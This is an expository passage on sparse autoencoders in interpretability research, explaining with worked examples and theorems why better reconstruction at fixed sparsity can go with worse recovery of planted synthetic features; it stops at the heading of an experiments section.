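# When better reconstruction at a given sparsity goes with worse recovery of the true features in sparse autoencoders

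## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and the two kinds of score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, seldom have a clear meaning because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction in the set stands for one concept that the language model uses.

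It is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the concepts a model represents, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers have mostly compared SAEs instead by how closely they reconstruct the model's activations with a given number of directions in use at a time. With synthetic data, researchers can check the SAE's directions directly because they chose the true ones. In some of these experiments, the SAE with the better reconstruction score had directions that matched the true ones less closely.

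### Features as directions

The idea that concepts are directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state it as an approximation. An activation vector $x$ is close to a weighted sum of fixed directions,

$$x \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i$ is the strength of that feature on the input, zero if the feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate this with the token "Canada", whose vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

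*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of reason to believe that neural networks represent features as directions. The first is the observation that in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as it would if gender and royalty each had a direction. The second is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, for which directions are the natural format. The hypothesis covers only the step from features to activations, so a feature such as "is written in French" can still be a very nonlinear function of the text.

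A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the other active features that overlap with it. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, the readings along the other two directions are negative, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, removes them, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the vector is the same as for an empty input.

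### The autoencoder and its usual score

Methods such as principal component analysis return at most $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions, too few for features in superposition. An SAE has more units than the activation has dimensions, often many times more. Researchers call these units latents and keep the word "feature" for what the model really represents. An SAE maps an activation $x$ to latent activations $a$, and those to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

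$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern to which one latent responds. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ recentres the input, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each latent starts to fire, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

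$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalises activity and $\mathcal{L}_p$ revives latents that have stopped firing. No term of the loss contains the true features. Training can reach them only by way of reconstruction and sparsity.

SAE designs differ largely in $\sigma$ and in how they keep activations sparse. Early ones used a plain ReLU and penalised the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks them. For example, if a latent should output 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the latent's activation, the loss is lowest when the latent outputs 1.5. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest latents on each input. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest across a batch of $b$ inputs, so an input that contains more features can use more latents while the average stays at $k$. After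 training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A penalty coefficient indirectly controls how many of its latents are active.

The average number of latents active per input is the SAE's L0. For reconstruction there are two common measures, the mean squared error (MSE) and the explained variance $R^2$:

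$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2} .$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0. Either measure, reported at a stated L0, is a sparsity–fidelity score.

A sparsity–reconstruction plot puts L0 on the horizontal axis and one of the two measures on the vertical. A researcher trains each design at several values of L0, joins each design's points into a curve, and ranks the designs by which curve is better at a given L0. The designs are compared at the same L0 because an SAE can usually reconstruct better by using more latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that researchers who compare SAEs this way treat L0 as a free choice and take better reconstruction at the same L0 as a sign of a more correct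 SAE.

### Planted data and recovery scores

Testing that assumption requires activations whose features the experimenter knows. The usual recipe extends an older model from the dictionary-learning literature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes it in full and scales it up to 16,384 features. The experimenter draws a unit-length direction $d_i$ for each feature. In the simplest experiments the directions are perpendicular, but they can't all be when there are more features than dimensions. The experimenter also gives each feature a firing probability $p_i$.

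For every sample, the generator draws a vector $g$ from a normal distribution with unit variances and a chosen correlation matrix, and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The threshold makes the feature fire with probability $p_i$. The correlations make some pairs fire together more often than chance, and others less often. A feature that fires gets the strength

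$$c_i = \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

with its own mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, and a feature that does not fire gets zero. The synthetic activation is the sum $\sum_i c_i d_i$, sometimes with a constant vector added. A hierarchy takes one more rule: the generator zeroes a specific feature ("golden retriever") whenever its parent ("dog") is absent.

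The directions $d_i$ are the planted features, and the average number of them active per input is the true L0. For example, five features that each fire with probability 0.4 have a true L0 of 2. The experimenter can also build an SAE without training by using the planted features as its dictionary. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the $d_i$, this ground-truth SAE has $W_{\text{dec}} = D$, $W_{\text{enc}} = D^{\top}$ and zero biases. When the directions are perpendicular, its encoder recovers every strength exactly. A TopK or BatchTopK rule can give it the same L0 as any SAE it is compared with.

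Recovery is the match between what an SAE has learned and what the experimenter planted. Most measures of it start from the absolute cosine similarity $|w_j \cdot d_i|$ between a decoder direction $w_j$, scaled to unit length, and a planted direction $d_i$, which is 1 if the two lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The best cosine similarity of a latent is the highest value it reaches with any planted feature. One can equally ask, for each planted feature, for the highest value that any latent reaches with it. Averages over latents have a weakness, since several latents can point at the same feature and all score well. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity largest, and averages over the pairs:

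$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(h, n)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i| ,$$

for $h$ latents and $n$ planted features.

Latent F1 measures firing instead. It treats a latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} ,$$

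averaged over latents. A latent can do badly on these measures because it has taken over the direction of a more general feature (absorption), because it mixes in correlated features that the SAE lacks the latents or the activity to represent alone (hedging), or because it stands for a whole combination of features (a composite latent).

### Two features, two latents

A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Two perpendicular features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, have strength 1 whenever they are present. Feature 1 appears alone on 20% of inputs, feature 2 alone on 10%, both on 20%, and neither on 50%, so the true L0 is 0.7. The SAE has two latents, no biases, and the same directions for encoding and decoding. At most one latent fires per input, the one with the larger pre-activation, or latent 1 if they are tied. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a similar setup with different numbers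 in a proof. Every non-empty input activates exactly one latent, so L0 is 0.5 for each dictionary below.

In all three dictionaries, latent 2 points along feature 2. In dictionary A, latent 1 points along feature 1, which makes A the ground-truth SAE. Latent 1 tilts towards feature 2 in dictionary B, and tilts further in dictionary C.

| | A (ground truth) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.89) |
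| L0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MSE | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Explained variance | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Best cosine similarity, latent 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Best cosine similarity, latent 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Latent F1 (average) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Dictionary A, the correct one, makes no error on single features. When both features are present it omits feature 2, a squared error of 1 on a fifth of the inputs, so its average error is 0.2. When only feature 1 is present, dictionary B's first latent activates at 0.8 and reconstructs the input as $(0.64, 0.48)$, a squared error of 0.36. When both are present, the same latent activates at 1.4 and gives $(1.12, 0.84)$, a squared error of 0.04. Dictionary B's average error is therefore $0.2 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$, less than half of dictionary A's. The total variance is $0.7 - 0.25 = 0.45$, and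 each dictionary's explained variance is 1 minus its average error divided by this total.

The recovery scores also conflict with one another. Latent 1 is further from feature 1 in C than in B, but its best cosine similarity is higher because it points nearly along feature 2, which latent 2 already covers. MCC penalizes this because it pairs latents with features one-to-one. F1 is the same for A and B because their latents fire on the same inputs. Even the correct dictionary gets an F1 of only 0.75, because the limit of one active latent keeps latent 2 silent on two-thirds of the occurrences of feature 2. If both latents may fire, A reconstructs every input perfectly at the true L0 of 0.7, while B's error rises to 0.25.

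### Why a good score seemed to imply the right features

The expectation came from the idea that if the data are sums of a few planted directions, a dictionary of those directions describes each input in very few terms, while a dictionary of other directions would need several latents to imitate one feature. Training that limits the number of active latents and penalises error should therefore end up at the planted directions. In the two-feature case, this works when both latents may fire but fails when only one may, because no dictionary can then describe every input exactly and the best compromise is a tilted latent.

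In an early test, *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with five active on average, unequal frequencies and correlated firing probabilities. The researchers trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, found each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, and averaged these values to score recovery. Recovery was good over almost a tenfold range of the penalty coefficient, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary did nearly as well. This mildly surprised them, because they had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well but recover the features badly.

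When the sparsity penalty was too weak, Sharkey and colleagues found low reconstruction loss but poor recovery, so they warned against choosing the penalty by reconstruction loss alone. On activations from a small transformer, the results of their indirect checks looked too different from the synthetic results for them to tell whether the SAE had found the right features. A later post, *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the synthetic result. The failure they saw came from too little sparsity, and comparing SAEs at matched L0 would seem to guard against that. An SAE that reconstructs better at matched L0 but has learned the wrong directions is the harder case for the standard plot.

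### Reversal, tie and shortfall

The comparison between dictionaries A and B is a reversal, meaning that the dictionary with worse recovery has the better sparsity–fidelity score. To show one, an experimenter needs both kinds of score for two dictionaries on the same data at the same L0, and one dictionary must recover the planted features better than the other. The ground-truth SAE is the cleanest choice for the dictionary with better recovery. If a trained SAE reconstructs better than the ground-truth SAE, bad luck in training cannot explain its wrong directions, because they score better than the true ones on the reconstruction objective. Two trained SAEs can also show a reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found one on their large benchmark, where SAEs that pick their latents one after another explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1.

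A and C are an example of a tie, in which two dictionaries have nearly equal scores but very different recovery. Showing a tie also requires comparing two dictionaries, and it requires an estimate of noise, usually from retraining with different random seeds, because whether two scores are "nearly equal" depends on how much the score varies between runs. A tie shows that the score fails to distinguish two dictionaries, which is a less serious fault than ranking them in the wrong order.

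A single dictionary is enough to show a shortfall, which is a respectable reconstruction score together with poor recovery. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 0.67 of the variance in data with 3,200 planted features, yet only 3 of those features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Establishing a reversal, where the dictionary with worse recovery reconstructs better, would also require the score of a better-recovering dictionary at the same L0, since a correct dictionary might have explained far more of the variance. The difference matters in practice because better optimisation may well improve both reconstruction and recovery after a shortfall, whereas after a reversal, optimising the same objective further at the same L0 can move the dictionary further from the planted features.

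## Proofs that the best-scoring dictionary can be the wrong one

Dictionary B scored better than the ground-truth SAE in an example with hand-picked numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, under their assumptions, some wrong dictionary always has a lower mean squared error than the true one when inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE may use. Noise can also make wrong directions optimal. Older theory on dictionary learning describes when neither problem arises.

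### Two features and one active latent

The first of their results, Theorem F.1, concerns two perpendicular features of unit length, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Feature 1 appears alone with probability $P_1$, feature 2 alone with probability $P_2$, and both together with probability $P_{12}$. The SAE has two latents and no biases. Its weights are tied, meaning each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Only one latent may fire per input. According to the theorem, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the two features.

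For the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fix latent 2 at $f_2$ and make latent 1 a mixture:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}} .$$

The true dictionary has $\alpha = 1$. A single active latent reconstructs only the part of the input that lies along its own direction, so the error is the squared length of the rest. If both features have strength 1 and latent 1 fires whenever feature 1 is present, the expected loss is

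$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\alpha)] = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2} .$$

The worked example sets $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$ and $P_2 = 0$, and leaves the other fifth of the inputs empty. The true dictionary makes no error when feature 1 is alone and loses all of feature 2 when both are present, so its expected loss is 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, so the expected loss is $0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$. With latent 2 fixed at $f_2$, the loss is lowest at $\alpha \approx 0.618$, where it is 0.153, so 0.6 is close to the best value.

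But latent 2 does nothing in this example, because feature 2 never appears alone. A direct calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what happens if latent 2 may move as well. Let latent 1 be $f_1$ and latent 2 be $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On the input $f_1$ the pre-activations are 1 and 0.71, so latent 1 fires and returns $f_1$. On the input $f_1+f_2$ they are 1 and 1.41, so latent 2 fires and returns

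$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt{2}} = f_1+f_2 .$$

Every input comes back exactly, and the loss is zero. L0 is 0.8, the same as for the true dictionary.

No other pair of directions does this, apart from changes of order and sign, because exact reconstruction with one active latent requires a latent along every direction in which inputs occur, and here there are two. The best solution therefore has one correct latent and one composite latent, rather than being a slightly rotated copy of the true dictionary. Because feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, the composite latent is also a case of absorption.

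### Any shortage of latents tilts the dictionary

The proof of Theorem F.1 compares particular values of $\alpha$, and its comparison of $\alpha = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ favours mixing only if $P_{12} > P_1/2$. Theorem F.2 removes this restriction and covers any number of perpendicular features and any TopK limit $K$. It starts from the true dictionary and tilts one latent slightly towards another feature:

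$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}} .$$

Write $m_i$ and $m_j$ for the strengths of the two features on an input. If latent $i$ does not fire, the tilt changes nothing. If it does fire, the squared error in the plane of $f_i$ and $f_j$ depends on what happens to feature $j$:

- Feature $j$ is present, but its latent misses the top $K$. The error is $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which has slope $-2m_im_j$ at $\varepsilon = 0$.
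- Feature $j$ is present and its latent fires. The error is $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2+m_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which has slope zero.
- Feature $j$ is absent. The error is $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which also has slope zero.

If $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present without a latent, the total is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{P}(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0 .$$

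The tilt lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and raises it by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss overall. If some inputs contain more than $K$ features, event $A$ has positive probability for some pair of features. The true dictionary is then not even a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there moves away.

The theorem's condition applies to individual inputs, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it in terms of the average. They write that the true L0 exceeds 1 whenever two features co-occur, but it was only 0.7 in the example with dictionaries A and B, where the features still competed for one latent. The distinction matters for TopK SAEs. For example, with five equally frequent, independent features and a true L0 of 2, 32% of inputs contain three or more features. A TopK SAE with $K = 2$ drops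 at least one feature on each of those inputs, so it meets the theorem's condition even though its L0 is correct. BatchTopK largely avoids this because its limit holds only on average.

### What a decoder bias changes

Assuming tied weights is harmless here because an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can represent any tied one. Any change that lowers the loss with tied weights therefore lowers it with separate weights too. The lack of biases is a more serious limitation.

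Both strengths are positive on event $A$, so the slope is negative for every pair of features that compete, and the tilt is always towards feature $j$. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with slightly too low an L0 behaved differently. Their latents took on a positive component of a positively correlated feature, a negative component of a negatively correlated one, and nothing of an uncorrelated one. A remark after the proof attributes the negative mixing to a change of sign in $\mathbb{E}[m_im_j \mid A]$, but this expectation cannot be negative because $m_i$ and $m_j$ are both positive on $A$.

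The trained SAEs had a decoder bias, and a further calculation outside the paper suggests that it explains most of the discrepancy. Let $b_j$ be the component of the bias along $f_j$. When latent $j$ is silent, the reconstruction contains $b_j$ whether feature $j$ is present or not, so the part left over is $m_j - b_j$. The slope becomes

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_i-b_i)(m_j-b_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ fires},\, j \text{ silent}\}\big].$$

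For the true dictionary, the best $b_j$ is the average of $m_j$ over the inputs on which latent $j$ is silent. Suppose feature $j$ has a strength close to 1 and appears on 40% of inputs, and latent $j$ misses it on a tenth of those. Latent $j$ is then silent on 64% of inputs, made up of the 60% without the feature and the 4% where it misses the feature, so $b_j = 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625$. The leftover is 0.9375 when latent $j$ misses the feature and $-0.0625$ when the feature is absent.

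If latent $i$ fires independently of feature $j$, the two terms cancel, as $0.04 \times 0.9375 - 0.60 \times 0.0625 = 0$, so the slope is zero and there is no reason to mix. If feature $j$ appears on 60% of the inputs where latent $i$ fires, the same sum is $+0.031$, and a positive tilt lowers the loss. At 20% the sum is $-0.031$, and a negative tilt lowers the loss. The trained SAEs show the same relation between co-occurrence and the sign of the tilt.

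So the bias has to account for the average of what the latents miss, which is much less than the average of the data. Subtracting the full average of feature $j$ (0.4 here) would give $0.04 \times 0.6 - 0.60 \times 0.4 \approx -0.22$, which would imply negative mixing between unrelated features.

The calculation also depends on the selection rule. With a large batch, BatchTopK works much like a fixed threshold, so whether latent $j$ fires depends only on its own pre-activation. Under per-input TopK, latent $i$ can push latent $j$ out of the top $K$, so their firing can be dependent even when the features are independent. If two independent features have similar strength, each is present in half of the inputs, and only one latent can fire, then the best bias is 0.2 and the sum is $0.125 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = +0.05$, so some positive mixing should remain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso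 did not test plain TopK and expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to it, but they probably would not for uncorrelated features.

### Noise and surplus latents

Even with the right number of latents active, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the true one if the data are noisy and there are many spare latents. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, prove this for sparse coding, the older method in which an optimiser searches for the best code for each input instead of computing it with an encoder. Their data are $y = Az + \eta$, where $A$ holds $p$ true directions in $d$ dimensions, $z$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries, and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate. The loss of a dictionary $B$ is the expected error of its best code with $k$ active entries:

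$$L(B,k) = \mathbb{E}\,\min_{\|\hat z\|_0 \le k} \|y - B\hat z\|^2 .$$

In the proof, $B$ contains a fine grid of combinations of two true directions, so any sum of $2k$ true directions is very nearly a sum of $k$ directions from $B$. The signal needs only $k$ true directions, so the other $k$ can fit noise. The loss of $B$ is therefore lower than that of $A$ by an amount of order $k\sigma^2$, while the average squared distance from a true direction to the nearest direction in $B$ is at least of order $\sigma^2$. Unlimited data, perfect optimisation or a stronger signal would not change the ranking.

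This reversal against the true dictionary is limited. The theorem does not show that the best dictionary must lack the true directions. Adding them to $B$ could only lower its loss further, and the result would contain every true direction along with a great many composites. The theorem also requires a very large $B$. For bounded codes, the required size is of order $p^2d$, or four million directions for 200 features in 100 dimensions, before any constant factor.

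The experiments of Chidambaram and colleagues used far smaller dictionaries, with 200 to 1,000 directions for 200 true ones in 100 dimensions. Each input had five active features and noise about as large as the signal. For every dictionary larger than the true one, training on the standard loss made recovery worse than at the start, even when training began with the true directions in place. When the noise was very weak, recovery was nearly perfect. The largest dictionary had as many directions as there were training samples, so it could have memorised them all, and some of the damage may come from the small sample rather than the loss.

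Their remedy is to hide part of each input, compute the code from the visible coordinates, and measure the error on the hidden ones. The noise in the hidden coordinates is independent of the noise in the visible ones, so fitting the visible noise doesn't reduce the error. They prove that if the true dictionary's directions overlap little on the visible coordinates, its loss under this masked objective approaches the lowest possible as the signal grows stronger. In the experiments, which hid a random tenth of the coordinates at each step, masking gave better recovery than the standard loss unless the noise was very weak. Masking would probably not remove the tilt in Theorem F.2, because a feature without a latent also contributes to the hidden coordinates.

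### Right directions with the wrong firing pattern

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 conference paper, examines the failures that the objective itself produces, apart from those caused by finite data or imperfect training. It attributes these failures to events, meaning which features occur together and how often. Merging several features into one latent and splitting one feature across several latents can both be optimal for the objective. Absorption and differences between random seeds arise as the SAE acquires latents one after another, because each latent changes what remains for the next one to explain. Reconstruction leads to the true features only in "structured event regimes", for example when inputs with a single active feature dominate.

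The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its firing pattern, and concludes that in general neither implies the other. In the composite solution to the worked example, latent 1 points exactly along feature 1 but fires on only half of the inputs that contain that feature, while latent 2 fires on exactly the inputs that contain feature 2 but points 45 degrees away from it. The true dictionary, limited to one active latent, has both directions right, but its second latent never fires if ties go to latent 1.

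| | True dictionary | $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| F1 of latent 1 for feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1 of latent 2 for feature 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This is a reversal when recovery is measured by MCC, but when it is measured by average F1, the composite dictionary has both the better score and the better recovery. Anyone claiming a reversal should therefore state which recovery measure they used.

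Because of superposition, an SAE can have the true feature directions but the wrong activations, even with no limit on the number of active latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation contains only the difference, 0.2. An SAE with the true directions assigns 0.2 to feature 2 and 0 to feature 3, and still reconstructs the activation perfectly. No encoder could reliably recover the true strengths, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

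They also give a formula for the gap between the two kinds of error. If $W$ holds the true directions and $r$ is the difference between the true strengths and the SAE's activations, then

$$\|Wr\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + r^{\top}(W^{\top}W - I)\,r .$$

The left side is the reconstruction error, which is 0 in the example, and $\|r\|^2$ is the error in the strengths, which is 1.28. Overlap between directions accounts for the whole difference. The event-regime paper adds that the encoder imposes its own limit, because a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot reproduce every firing pattern, even when the activation contains enough information to determine it.

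### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are optimal if features are so rare that nearly every non-empty input contains just one. They assume that no two directions have a positive overlap, so the ReLU removes all interference when a feature appears alone, and the reconstruction is exact.

They make two stronger claims that do not hold as stated. One is that for features in regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs or triangles, the true directions minimise the loss even when many features are active together. The proof shows only that the residual averages to zero, which does not establish a minimum. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane give a counterexample. Four ReLU latents along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes reconstruct every point of the plane exactly, whereas latents along the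 three true directions make errors when features co-occur.

They also claim that under extreme sparsity, with as many latents as features, the true directions are the only solution. In the proof, they work through the case of two perpendicular features and extend the result to all cases. But suppose four planted features lie along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. An SAE whose four latents are all rotated from these directions by the same angle also reconstructs every input exactly. It needs two active latents for an input that contains one feature, so a limit of one active latent would rule it out. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, plot a trained example of this kind, with near-zero loss and learned directions that match none of the four planted ones.

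Experiments do support the broader link between sparsity and recovery. Cui and colleagues compressed 200 planted features into 20 dimensions and found that as the features became rarer, fewer of them activated the same latent. In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), unsupervised dictionary learning did notably worse with more than one active feature per input, and even with one, recovery was incomplete, with an MCC of about 0.86.

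### Wrong solutions that also score badly

Training can also get stuck at a wrong dictionary that is not optimal. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features that occur one at a time, and two latents, only one of which can fire on any input. Latent 1 fires for both features and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while latent 2 never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, do not lower the loss. Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum, and prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents that gives some latent more than one feature.

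The loss at these points is positive. In the example it is 1, summed over both features, whereas the true dictionary has zero loss, so a comparison at matched L0 ranks the two correctly. Tang and colleagues found that resetting silent latents during training lowered the final loss of an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. No similar fix would help under Theorem F.2, where the gradient points away from the true dictionary. Tang and colleagues also attribute absorption to partial minima, but these cannot fully explain it, since the absorbing pair $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has zero loss.

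### When exact reconstruction does imply recovery

In classical dictionary learning, a sparse description is unique under certain conditions. One such condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that if the spark is above $2m$, no input has two different exact codes with at most $m$ active entries each. If an input had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that sums to zero.

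Computing the spark is impractical for large dictionaries, so researchers use the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two directions. A spark above $2m$ follows if

$$\mu\,(2m-1) < 1 .$$

Chidambaram and colleagues assume a condition of this form for their masking theorem. Wang and colleagues state the weaker $\mu(m-1) < 1$, which is not enough. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another satisfy it for $m = 2$, although each is a linear combination of the other two.

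These conditions make the code unique once the dictionary is known. Determining the dictionary as well requires varied data. If features 1 and 2 always occur together with varying strengths, their inputs fill a plane, and any two independent directions in that plane describe them equally well. Adding inputs that combine features 1 and 3 fills a second plane, which meets the first only along feature 1. With enough such combinations, a dictionary with as many latents as features can describe each input with $m$ latents only if its latents lie along the true directions.

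The worked example lacks this variety, because feature 2 never appears without feature 1. Allowing two active latents does not make the true dictionary score best. With separate encoder weights, a dictionary of $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ still reconstructs every input exactly, and it uses 0.8 latents on average, while the true dictionary uses 1.2.

The best-scoring dictionary can also be wrong when more latents may fire than there are active true features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if the data lie along a single direction $v$ and two or more latents may fire, infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error. For example, two latents can have the directions $\cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, the $u$ parts cancel and leave a multiple of $v$. If $\theta$ is near 90 degrees, both latents are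 almost perpendicular to the only feature in the data.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar failure in trained SAEs. Reconstruction error was close to its floor, but fewer than 4% of the planted features had a match, and about ten times as many latents were active as there should have been. In one setting, even the best of five sparsity penalties produced a match above 0.9 for an average of only 23 of 256 features.

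If all the conditions in the table hold, the true features are recovered up to the order and scale of the latents. Each failure above violates at least one of these conditions.

| Condition | Failure without it | Error compared with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Enough latents may fire for every feature in the input | Tilted and composite latents (Theorems F.1 and F.2) | Lower |
| No more latents fire than there are features in the input | Rotated axes, latents almost perpendicular to the feature | Equal |
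| No noise and no surplus latents | Grid of two-feature combinations that fits noise | Lower |
| Spark above $2m$ | Opposite features cancel, so strengths are wrong | Equal (the directions are the true ones) |
| Features occur in varied combinations | $f_1$ with $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ when two latents may fire | Equal, with fewer active latents |
| Reconstruction is exact | One latent shared by two features, the other silent | Higher |

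A researcher cannot confirm from an SAE's own score that these conditions hold. Wang and colleagues cite a result from *Position* (2025), a paper on whether SAEs learn the same features from run to run. They summarise it as showing that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error must have a spark above $2k$, which would make its features unique. The SAEs from the single-direction data are a counterexample to that summary, because they have zero error but contain pairs of exactly opposite directions, so their spark is 2. The implication holds only if the data include every combination of $k$ learned latents, and a researcher would have to know the features to check that.

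The coherence condition is also demanding. When directions in a 2,500-dimensional space outnumber the dimensions many times over, some pair must overlap by about 0.02 or more, so the condition can guarantee uniqueness for only about 25 active features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a result by Wu and Yu under which the true dictionary remains locally identifiable with on the order of $1/\mu^2$ active features, which would be in the thousands here if the constant were close to 1.

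Finally, the guarantee applies to a perfect solution, which training may not reach. Wang and colleagues planted 100 random directions in 80 dimensions with five active per input, a setting in which the spark condition almost certainly holds. Ordinary TopK SAEs with the correct $k$ had a mean squared error of 0.026 and an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the planted features after one-to-one matching. A variant that learns its latents in a fixed order did better on both reconstruction and recovery, with an error of 0.007 and a similarity of 0.81.

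## Small experiments in which too few or too many latents are active

Theorem F.2 proves that training moves away from the true dictionary when some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, but it does not establish how far training moves. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this on two synthetic models, one with five planted features and one with fifty, mostly with BatchTopK SAEs.

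### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

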